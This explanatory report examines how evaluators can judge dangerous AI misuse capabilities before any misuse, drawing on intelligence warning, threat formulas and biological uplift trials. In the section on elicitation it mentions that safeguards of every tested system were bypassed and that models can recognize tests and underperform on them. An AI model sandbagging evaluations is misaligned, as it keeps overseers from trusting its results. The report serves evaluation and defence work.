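# Judging Dangerous AI Capabilities Before Anyone Has Misused Them

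## The question and the terms it needs

Dangerous capability evaluation tests an AI system for abilities that a person could use to cause serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. AI companies do most of this testing themselves, usually before they release a model, and government institutes and outside specialists do some of it. Evaluators can get results suggesting that a model could help someone do grave harm when nobody has reported such harm. The company must still decide whether to release the model, release it with added safeguards, or keep it from most customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

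In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Anthropic described the protections it added to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precautionary response to improving scores on the company's tests. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.

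Intelligence services have worked on a similar problem for about eighty years, because they too must judge attacks that have not happened. Borrowing from them requires care with terms, because engineers and intelligence analysts can mean different things by "capability".

### Capability, intent and uplift

A latent misuse capability is an ability of an AI system that could help someone cause harm but that no one is known to have misused. For example, a model has such a capability if it could coach an amateur through a hard laboratory procedure but, as far as anyone knows, only students and scientists have asked it to.

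The label "latent" applies to a particular use of a particular system, so it can fit one model and not another from the same company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state spies and ordinary criminals who used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to help them break into networks between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Help with network intrusion was therefore still latent in those models, although it was well documented in the weaker ones.

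Capability, as analysts use the term, is what an actor can do with the tools available to it. A chemist with a laboratory can make things that the same chemist cannot make in a kitchen. Because capability depends on the actor, the same model can be dangerous when some people use it and nearly useless to others. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it still added safeguards to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company no longer offers the same assurance about sophisticated users for its current models.

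Intent is whether an actor wants to do the harm and would try. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same question, but only the poisoner has intent, and AI companies can have trouble telling the two apart. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases in which Anthropic found people using its models for biological research that could also aid a weapon. In one, ABC News reports, a user asked for help with a grant application to study changes in the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry. Even with access to the conversations, Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, because such work can lead to vaccines as well as to worse pathogens.

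Uplift is how much better an actor does with the AI system than with the best tools it had before. If novices complete a task three times in ten with a search engine and five times in ten with the model, the uplift is two more successes in ten attempts. Anthropic's misuse reports use the word more broadly to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Evaluators can apply that broader measure only to a real operation, so before release they can only estimate uplift from trials.

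### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about an AI system X and a malicious use Y into three stages: plausibility (can X do Y at all?), performance (how well does X do Y?) and observed use (does anyone use X to do Y?).

Most judgments of plausibility come from red-teamers, experts who act as hostile users. They identify the skills Y requires, decide what would count as the system doing Y, and then try to get the system to do it. They don't need to produce the harmful thing itself. If a model can design new harmless compounds, it could plausibly design harmful ones. Goldstein and Sastry also recommend leaving a safety margin by treating Y as plausible when a model falls just short but might succeed with further training or better tools.

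A failure at this stage is harder to interpret than a success, because the red-teamers may have asked badly. In one study that Goldstein and Sastry cite, putting "Take a deep breath" in front of a task improved a model's results. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, has no obvious stopping point, and more of it might always reveal something. Current tests therefore cannot rule out a given harmful capability, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges.

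Performance matters because a system that has done something once may do it unreliably or at great expense, and a criminal will take an easier option if there is one. Evaluators measure performance through written benchmarks, experiments on people, and comparisons with the tools an attacker already has. Without the comparison, a result can mislead. In June 2023, a preprint reported that MIT students had got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the study had not checked whether the students would have done as well with Google. Goldstein and Sastry describe a "messier picture" from later studies that did measure uplift.

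Some performance tests take place in the real world. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often, so the method would probably work for someone who wanted to fake public opinion. An experiment can hardly show whether anyone wants to do this. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the most informative trial would be to give a new system to a real propaganda group, which would be unethical.

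An evaluator facing a latent misuse capability has evidence only about plausibility and performance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls capability assessments an imperfect proxy for risk, which is what the decision-maker wants to know about. Much of what these assessments leave out about risk is information about people.

Observed use would supply some of it. The term covers only misuse that someone has detected and reported. Goldstein and Sastry look for three things in observed use.

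- Application: what people do with the system. Evaluators may worry that terrorists will use a model to invent a chemical weapon, while real terrorists use it to plan the timing and communications of an ordinary attack. The chemistry tests would then have looked in the wrong place.
- Actor: who does it. The culprit may turn out to be a state with few chemists of its own, and diplomatic pressure is a remedy against a state that would be pointless against a small cell.
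- Frequency: how often it happens. One person asking one question is a different problem from dozens of groups asking routinely, with follow-up questions that suggest they mean to act.

Predictions made without such evidence can be wrong about both who will misuse a technology and how. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

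A cyber case shows how much a single observation can add. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the tool against about 30 targets, both for advice on intrusions and to carry them out. The investigation revealed who was misusing the tool, how, and at roughly what scale. By September 2026 Anthropic had found actors of every class it investigated, down to lone individuals, working the same way. No test of the model could have established how far and how fast the practice would spread.

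Observed use is also incomplete evidence, because much misuse goes undetected and the undetected cases may differ systematically from the detected ones. People who ignored one generation of a system may also start using the next. Goldstein and Sastry therefore advise policymakers against relying on any single stage.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

Whatever the evidence, an evaluator eventually has to either raise an alarm or keep quiet, and can make two kinds of error. A missed warning is judging a real threat absent or remote, such as by clearing a model that then helps someone carry out an attack. A false alarm is judging a threat real or near when it is not. If a harmless model is withheld as a result, this harms the scientists, programmers and others who would have used it well.

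The relation between the two errors is the subject of signal detection theory, which grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, applies it to intelligence analysis. Evidence comes in degrees, but an alarm is either on or off, so the analyst has to choose a threshold, a strength of evidence at which to sound it. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. How well the analyst can tell the two kinds of case apart is a separate quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

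d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a distance on the standard bell curve. With d′ fixed at 2, a fairly good detector, three choices of threshold give these results:

| Threshold | Real threats missed | Harmless cases that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% |
| Middling | 16% | 16% |
| Lenient | 2% | 50% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and moving the threshold only lowers one error rate by raising the other. To reduce both, the analyst needs better evidence or a better way of reading it. At a d′ of 3, for example, a threshold in the middle brings each error down to about 7%. For an AI evaluator, that means better tests. Until those exist, the choice of threshold depends on which mistake would do more harm, and a test score doesn't measure that.

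People often move the threshold in reaction to the last mistake. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, tracked an Iraqi jet but did not consider it hostile. Its missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks it likely that the first disaster made commanders readier to fire, and suggests that the failure to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001 similarly made the mistaken warning about Iraqi weapons more likely. Two pairs of events cannot prove this, but laboratory experiments show that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of errors change.

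When the people a test looks for are rare, most of those it flags may be innocent, even if the test is excellent. McClelland gives the example of a company that drug-tests 1,000 employees, 20 of whom are users. The test catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so it flags 19 users and 49 innocent people. An employee who tests positive therefore has only a 28% chance of being a user. The same arithmetic applies to a company searching its customers for the few who intend harm.

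### What intelligence warning can lend

The American discipline of warning intelligence grew out of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and its practitioners have argued ever since about how to raise an alarm before the evidence is complete. Their most useful distinction for this report is between strategic and tactical warning, which Davis (2003) explains in an essay for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of threat is growing, without the time, place or attacker specified, for example, "AI tools are making hospital networks easier to break into." Tactical warning is notice of a particular attack, specific enough to act on, for example, "this group will try to break into this hospital on Friday."

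Davis compares the two with protecting a house. The owner cannot know when a burglar will come, but can still buy better locks, lights and an alarm. The owner pays for them without ever being sure that a burglar was coming, and may be ridiculed for it. Officials are in the same position, and they remember earlier warnings that came to nothing. Some of those warnings were false, while others were about real dangers that receded before any attack, and the two can look much the same from the outside.

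Specialists disagree on these terms. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, finds so many conflicting uses of "strategic" and "tactical" that he would retire both words. The American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo, in an influential Cold War definition, reserved strategic warning for the judgement that the enemy has decided, or has probably decided, to use force. Davis's definition suits AI better because it does not require a known enemy. Before a model is released, there are no outside users to watch, so an evaluator's tests can generally support strategic warning at most.

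The comparison with Cold War warning analysis is weakest because AI evaluators have no particular enemy to study. Cold War analysts mostly watched one rival, the Soviet Union, for signs of a few kinds of attack, and they could study its forces and leaders for decades. An AI evaluator has to consider anyone who might use the model. The *International AI Safety Report* put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot monitor its users or recall it.

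The evaluator has one advantage over Cold War analysts, who had to infer what Soviet weapons could do from fragments of evidence. A developer has the system itself and can test it, alter it or delay its release. But the developer has no named adversary to assess, so it usually works from a set of imagined types. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such types by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. All six concern what an actor could do, so evidence about whether anyone with those means wants to do harm has to come from another source.

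## Threat as a product of capability and intent

An analyst who has some evidence of what an actor can do, and some of what it wants, still has to combine the two. The usual method is to multiply them. Defence analysts learn the rule "threat = capability × intent", which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a 1958 article by the American political scientist J. David Singer about the Cold War arms build-up. Singer's own version was more careful:

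perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Later users of the formula dropped the words "perceived" and "estimated", which had made clear that it describes an observer's judgment. Capability and intent are both the observer's estimates, so a country can fear a neighbour that has no plans to attack, or feel safe in the week before an invasion.

### What multiplication implies

If an analyst scores each term from 0 to 1 and gives a rival 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for intent, the perceived threat is their product, 0.4. Halving either score halves the threat, so in principle disarming a rival works as well as making peace with it. Singer, writing about disarmament, proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, not through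 disarmament.

When threat is the product of capability and intent, it is zero if either one is zero. If the two scores were added instead, a friendly state with a large arsenal could score higher than a hostile state with a modest one. A product better fits the fact that American officials do not worry about British nuclear missiles.

Setting intent to zero does no harm when the analyst has good grounds for it, as with an ally of many decades, but the grounds are poor for a latent misuse capability. If an evaluator enters zero because nobody is known to have misused the model, the calculated threat will be zero however capable the model is. With even a small number instead, a tenfold rise in capability raises the threat tenfold. Errors also multiply, so if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of nine.

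Singer's scores have no units. A threat of 0.4 is worse than a threat of 0.2, but nobody can say how many attacks either amounts to. Risk analysts use a related formula with more definite terms:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, examine a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to get expected harm. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the harm that a successful attack does. Intent mainly affects threat. Capability affects both threat and vulnerability, because a skilled attacker is more likely to succeed and, knowing this, may be more likely to try.

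The formula works well for floods. Engineers were using it to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). For floods, threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, and vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails when it does. If such a flood comes once in 100 years on average, the levee has a one-in-five chance of failing, and a failure would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

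The Council's committee judged the department's natural hazard models to be near the state of the art. But for terrorism, it called multiplying the same three terms "not an adequate calculation tool", because the terms depend on and feed back into one another. It still thought they were a sensible way to break down risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which applies the formula to AI, also treats it as a heuristic and warns against reading it as a literal equation.

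### Attackers who choose and adapt

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, found that the formula's numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the risks of separate targets cannot simply be added together, and that the formula ignores correlations among its terms.

Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average chance of success can misstate a threat when the two are correlated. Suppose a warehouse has a guard on half of all nights, and a burglar comes on half of all nights. A break-in succeeds whenever the guard is away and fails whenever the guard is there. If the burglar's choice of nights is unrelated to the guard's schedule, he succeeds on a quarter of all nights, which is the result of multiplying the averages. But if he watches the building and comes only when the guard is away, he succeeds on half of all nights. If he has the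 guard's schedule backwards, he never succeeds. The averages are the same in all three cases, so the analyst needs the chance of success on the nights the burglar picks, which depends on how he picks them.

Attackers also react to what defenders think. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker carries out the third, so the two attacks that the experts ranked highest have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might attempt whichever attack the defender's experts think most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

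Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, a conventional analyst would predict B with certainty and recommend protecting only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. Six times in ten he learns that it will, and uses it. Otherwise he turns to A. Protecting only against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. By the same logic, an AI model that helped an attacker check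 a plan in advance could change which attack he chose as well as how likely he was to succeed.

The risk analyst Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples reveal little about real assessments. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is sound, though a counterexample cannot show how often the formula misleads people in practice.

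Cox prefers models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. The National Research Council recommended that the department explore such models, along with game theory and methods that update the probability of attack as evidence comes in. Models of an attacker's best response require some idea of what the attacker wants, so they are more useful against a particular terrorist group than against everyone who might open an account with an AI company.

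### How capability can create intent

Both formulas mislead if the analyst treats intent as fixed. A state needs years to build an army or a weapons laboratory, but its government can change its aims in a day. Abbot E. Smith, a historian who worked on intelligence estimates, warned in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956) that national objectives change, sometimes without a change of government. He noted that few people would have predicted that Tito would turn against Stalin or that the United States would abandon isolationism.

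A new capability can also create an intent to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 30% and the actual chance is 20%. The attacker never tries, so an analyst looking at the record may conclude that nobody intends an attack. Then a new tool raises the chance to 40%, and the attacker starts trying. If the analyst still sets intent at zero, they will calculate a threat of zero, although each attempt now has a 40% chance of success.

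An evaluator who multiplies an AI model's measured uplift by the past rate of attempts will underestimate the risk if better odds of success lead more people to try. How many more would try is an empirical question, and some people may not care about the odds.

### Judging by capability alone

If intent is this hard to determine, an analyst might leave it out. By Smith's account, American military doctrine in the 1950s came close to doing so. An intelligence officer listed the courses of action that the enemy could physically take and that would affect the commander's mission. The stricter teachers forbade omitting any consequential action merely because it seemed improbable. Some held that even the commander must prepare for every action on the list as if the enemy were sure to take it, although Smith doubted that any competent commander had ever done so.

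The doctrine is attractive because analysts can usually establish what is physically impossible for an enemy, but need far more guesswork to decide what is politically or psychologically impossible for it. Rosato argues similarly in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions.

Other scholars think some behaviour does reveal intentions, if it requires a sacrifice. A hostile state can promise peace as easily as a friendly one, so the promise reveals little, but a hostile state is less likely to give up weapons or withdraw an army. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have both developed this idea, and they were among the four scholars who answered Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

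An AI company has few hard-to-fake signals of a user's intent, because a poisoner can type a harmless question as easily as anyone else. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, it may also remain available after its first users' intentions have changed. The argument for judging by capability is therefore stronger for AI than for states.

The objection to judging threats by capability alone is that it makes every able actor a threat. Smith gives the example of Britain, which could conquer Iceland. American interests would suffer if it did, but nobody in Washington worried about this, because the conquest would serve no known British aim. Any important country can do so many things that a full list would be useless to people who must set priorities. In the same way, a model that helps virologists would count as equally threatening whether its users were ten vaccine laboratories or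 ten terrorist cells.

Assuming the worst also has drawbacks. According to *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief based on Rosato's article, great powers that cannot be confident of each other's peaceful intentions build up their forces and alliances, which may set off arms races, crises or even wars. An AI company that distrusts every customer will raise many false alarms.

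Smith proposed a compromise in which analysts could leave out a course of action if it served none of the country's aims, if the country's politics or morals ruled it out, or if it would do the country more harm than good. They should do this by "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible". Analysts also kept some improbable actions in their estimates because so much was at stake. Smith thought it highly improbable that the Soviet Union would deliberately risk general war with the United States, but every estimate of the country included its ability to wage one.

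This compromise suits AI evaluators better than either extreme. They could drop a minor misuse that nobody seems to want, and keep a catastrophic one on the list even when there is little evidence of intent. Someone still has to consider intent when judging which misuses are improbable, but a rough judgement will often be enough.

Smith also distinguished gross capability, which is what an actor could do if nobody resisted, from net capability, which is what it could do against the resistance it would meet. If two rivals grow stronger in the same proportion, both gain gross capability but neither gains net capability. An AI model that finds software flaws for attackers and defenders alike raises the gross capability of both, and a test of the model alone cannot establish which side gains on balance.

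### How governments have read intentions

Governments try to judge each other's intentions regardless of what theorists advise. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how they do this, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

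Intelligence services mostly inferred intent from military strength. The British Chiefs of Staff expected Germany to base its decision on war on its readiness, and in April 1938 they estimated it would not be ready before January 1942. Political leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain gave weight to Hitler's private assurances. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform his view of Soviet aims. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same major Soviet concessions as Reagan but did not change his mind.

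Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet capabilities, and then used those capabilities to infer Soviet intentions. Using such estimates in Singer's formula counts the same evidence twice. If estimated intent rises in proportion to estimated capability, doubling the capability estimate quadruples the perceived threat, even though nobody has learned anything new about what the adversary wants.

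Yarhi-Milo shows that senior officials with the same evidence reached opposite conclusions about intentions, which is a reason to distrust any confident figure for intent. She did not test whether those conclusions were correct, so she does not show that intentions are unreadable. Her British case also counts against judging by capability alone. The Chiefs of Staff judged largely by capability, and war came more than two years before the date they had given. American analysts later made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons.

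All three cases concern a democracy watching one named government, whereas AI evaluators usually have no named adversary. The most applicable part is Yarhi-Milo's explanation that intelligence services relied on military strength because it was what they measured best. AI companies may be similarly tempted to treat a test score as a measure of threat.

### Many unknown actors

Singer was thinking about rival states. When the attacker could be anyone, the question of whether "the actor" intends harm has no single answer, and it is more useful to estimate how many people would try. An evaluator can apply Brown and Cox's first two terms, the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds, to each group of potential attackers and add up the results:

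expected successes per year = sum over groups of (number of actors × yearly chance of trying × chance of success)

The figures in this example are purely illustrative.

| Group | Number of actors | Yearly chance of trying | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert groups | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Motivated novices | 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

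Intent here is a rate, the share of novices who try in a given year. If an investigator picked 100 of these novices at random, probably none of them would be going to try this year, yet the whole group makes 100 attempts. An estimate of zero intent is therefore hard to defend when the group is large.

The total is 0.03 successes a year, or one in about 33 years. If a new model doubles the experts' chance of success to 0.4, their contribution rises to 0.04 and the total to 0.05. If the model instead raises the novices' chance tenfold, to 0.001, their contribution rises to 0.1 and the total to 0.12, or one success in about eight years. The chance of at least one success within a decade would then be about 70%, up from about 26% without the model. A novice with the model would still fail 999 times in 1,000, so anyone watching a few novices try could easily conclude that the model was no help.

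Doubling any one of a group's three inputs doubles its contribution, so an input's importance depends on how far it could move. Experts who already succeed one time in five can improve at most fivefold, which limits their contribution to 0.1 unless their number grows or they try more often. The novices' chance of success could rise a thousandfold and still be only one in ten. In this example, a new model could change the total most by raising the novices' chance of success.

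It is also among the hardest to estimate. Few trials are large enough to detect a success rate of one in 10,000, and nobody has a reliable count of how many people would try. The National Research Council found that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10, or even more, is not uncommon in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards, where analysts have far better records. If the novices' chance of trying and chance of success could each be ten times higher or lower than the table assumes, their contribution could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 1, or from one success in 10,000 years to one every year. Both errors would have to be in the same direction to reach those extremes, but even a much narrower range would be far larger than the effect of doubling the experts' chance of success.

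The objections to the risk formula also apply to this sum. The people who try may not be typical of their group. Suppose the most skilled tenth of the novices each have a one in 1,000 chance of success and the rest have none. The average for the group is still one in 10,000, but if all 100 attempts come from the most skilled tenth, the expected number of successes is 0.1 instead of 0.01. A better chance of success may also lead more people to try. If the tenfold improvement in the novices' chance of success also tripled their chance of trying, they would add 0.3 to the sum instead of 0.1.

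The sum also counts every success equally. If a successful expert attack killed 100 times as many people as a successful novice one, experts would account for 20 times as many expected deaths as novices, even after the novices' tenfold improvement. An evaluator most concerned about the largest disasters might therefore study experts first, while one estimating how often attacks will succeed should start with novices.

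## Measuring a capability that nobody has used

The chance of success is the easiest input to that sum to study before anyone has misused a model. Evaluators choose a harmless task that resembles part of the harmful one, and compare how well people do it with and without the model. The result depends heavily on the people, task and comparison they choose.

### Naming the harm, the actor and the bottleneck

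Testing whether a model "helps with biological weapons" requires first deciding what kind of help counts, and for whom. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model in April 2026, sets two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could significantly help stronger actors, such as a moderately funded team with experts, to make a new weapon potentially far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed the lower threshold and applied safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one.

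That judgement depends on what "significantly help" means. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading, many models already help expert teams significantly, because they make people more productive. It interprets the higher threshold as something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert.

The next task is to find the bottleneck, the step at which this actor usually fails. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of getting a workable plan but only a 1% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 0.8%. A model that made every plan workable would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while one that raised the chance of carrying out the plan to 10% would raise it to 8%. An evaluator who tested only planning would miss the larger increase.

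*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that untrained people doing biology are often limited by a lack of skill rather than knowledge. Trained people may face a different limit, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

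### Getting the model's best performance

A model's score depends on how much effort evaluators put into elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

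Most gains from better elicitation are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of work on a model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The new scaffold raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The model also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text it had needed before, so good elicitation can make an attack cheaper as well as more likely to work.

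Refusals can also hide a capability, because a model that declines to answer scores zero even though a determined attacker might get around the refusal. The Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it therefore included a version without the training that makes the model refuse. It also gave the model search and research tools, rewrote prompts after failures, and reported the highest score from several versions on its automated tests. Models can sometimes recognize a test or underperform on it, so a low score may understate what they can do.

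When people take part in the test, the result also depends on how well they use the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If the model alone does better than people using it, as often happens, they are getting less out of it than a more practised user might.

### Comparing with what the actor already has

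Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what would exist without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its framework for judging open-weight models on this comparison. The comparison matters in practice because if an attacker could do just as well with a search engine, withholding the model would prevent little harm and deprive its other users of substantial benefits.

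*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. The evaluator first specifies the threat, then assesses the existing risk, and then assesses the existing defences. Next, the evaluator presents evidence of the marginal risk, analyses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and found the existing research insufficient to characterize the marginal risk of open models.

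The choice of baseline for the comparison is not obvious. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. If it compared each model only with the previous one, five successive models could each make an attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed without causing alarm, yet together make success 7.6 times as likely. But if attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, a 2023 baseline exaggerates how much harm a company would prevent by withholding its own. An old baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has added overall, and a current one is better for judging how much one more release would add.

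Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has created a new capability. The ratio is easy to compare across studies but does not show the absolute numbers. A rise from one success in a million to five in a million gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%.

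### What the uplift trials found

Most of the detailed public evidence about biological uplift comes from written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology benchmarks, and both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic asked people to write laboratory protocols. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

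| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks | About 5% correct with the internet alone, over 17% with AI; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Write a protocol for recovering a virus | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9) |
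| Anthropic | 28 PhD-level biologists | Write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | 4.3 fatal errors on average with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6 (out of a possible 18) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Carry out three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished with the internet alone, 5.2% with AI; risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The odds ratios look larger than the improvements they describe. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, or about 3.4-fold, while the odds rose from one to 19 to about one to five. The gap between the two measures widens as success becomes more common. If 5% of the Institute's internet group wrote a feasible protocol, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise the rate to 20%. If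 half of them did, it would raise the rate to 82%, less than double.

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

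On the remaining benchmark, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it was the part where AI would have helped. If so, providing the paper removed the uplift. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this explanation is uncertain.

In Anthropic's trial, any one of the 18 possible fatal errors would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made fewer of these errors than the ten using Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reports that they wrote significantly better protocols than the six people with only the internet. But no participant wrote a complete protocol, and even the best one had two fatal errors, so none would have worked.

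Such small groups also make differences between models hard to interpret. People using Opus 4.6 made one more fatal error on average than people in an earlier trial who used its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the gap may be due to the schedule or chance rather than the models.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in biology, and had to pick their own materials from an inventory. The models' safety filters were off.

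Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 with the internet alone. There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also succeeded at 21 of the 22 individual steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

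### Why plans improve more than laboratory work

A model can do most of a written task by itself. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol alone, its five attempts averaged 4.0 fatal errors, about the same as the biologists who used it, so a person who copied the model's answer would have done about as well as one who thought hard about it.

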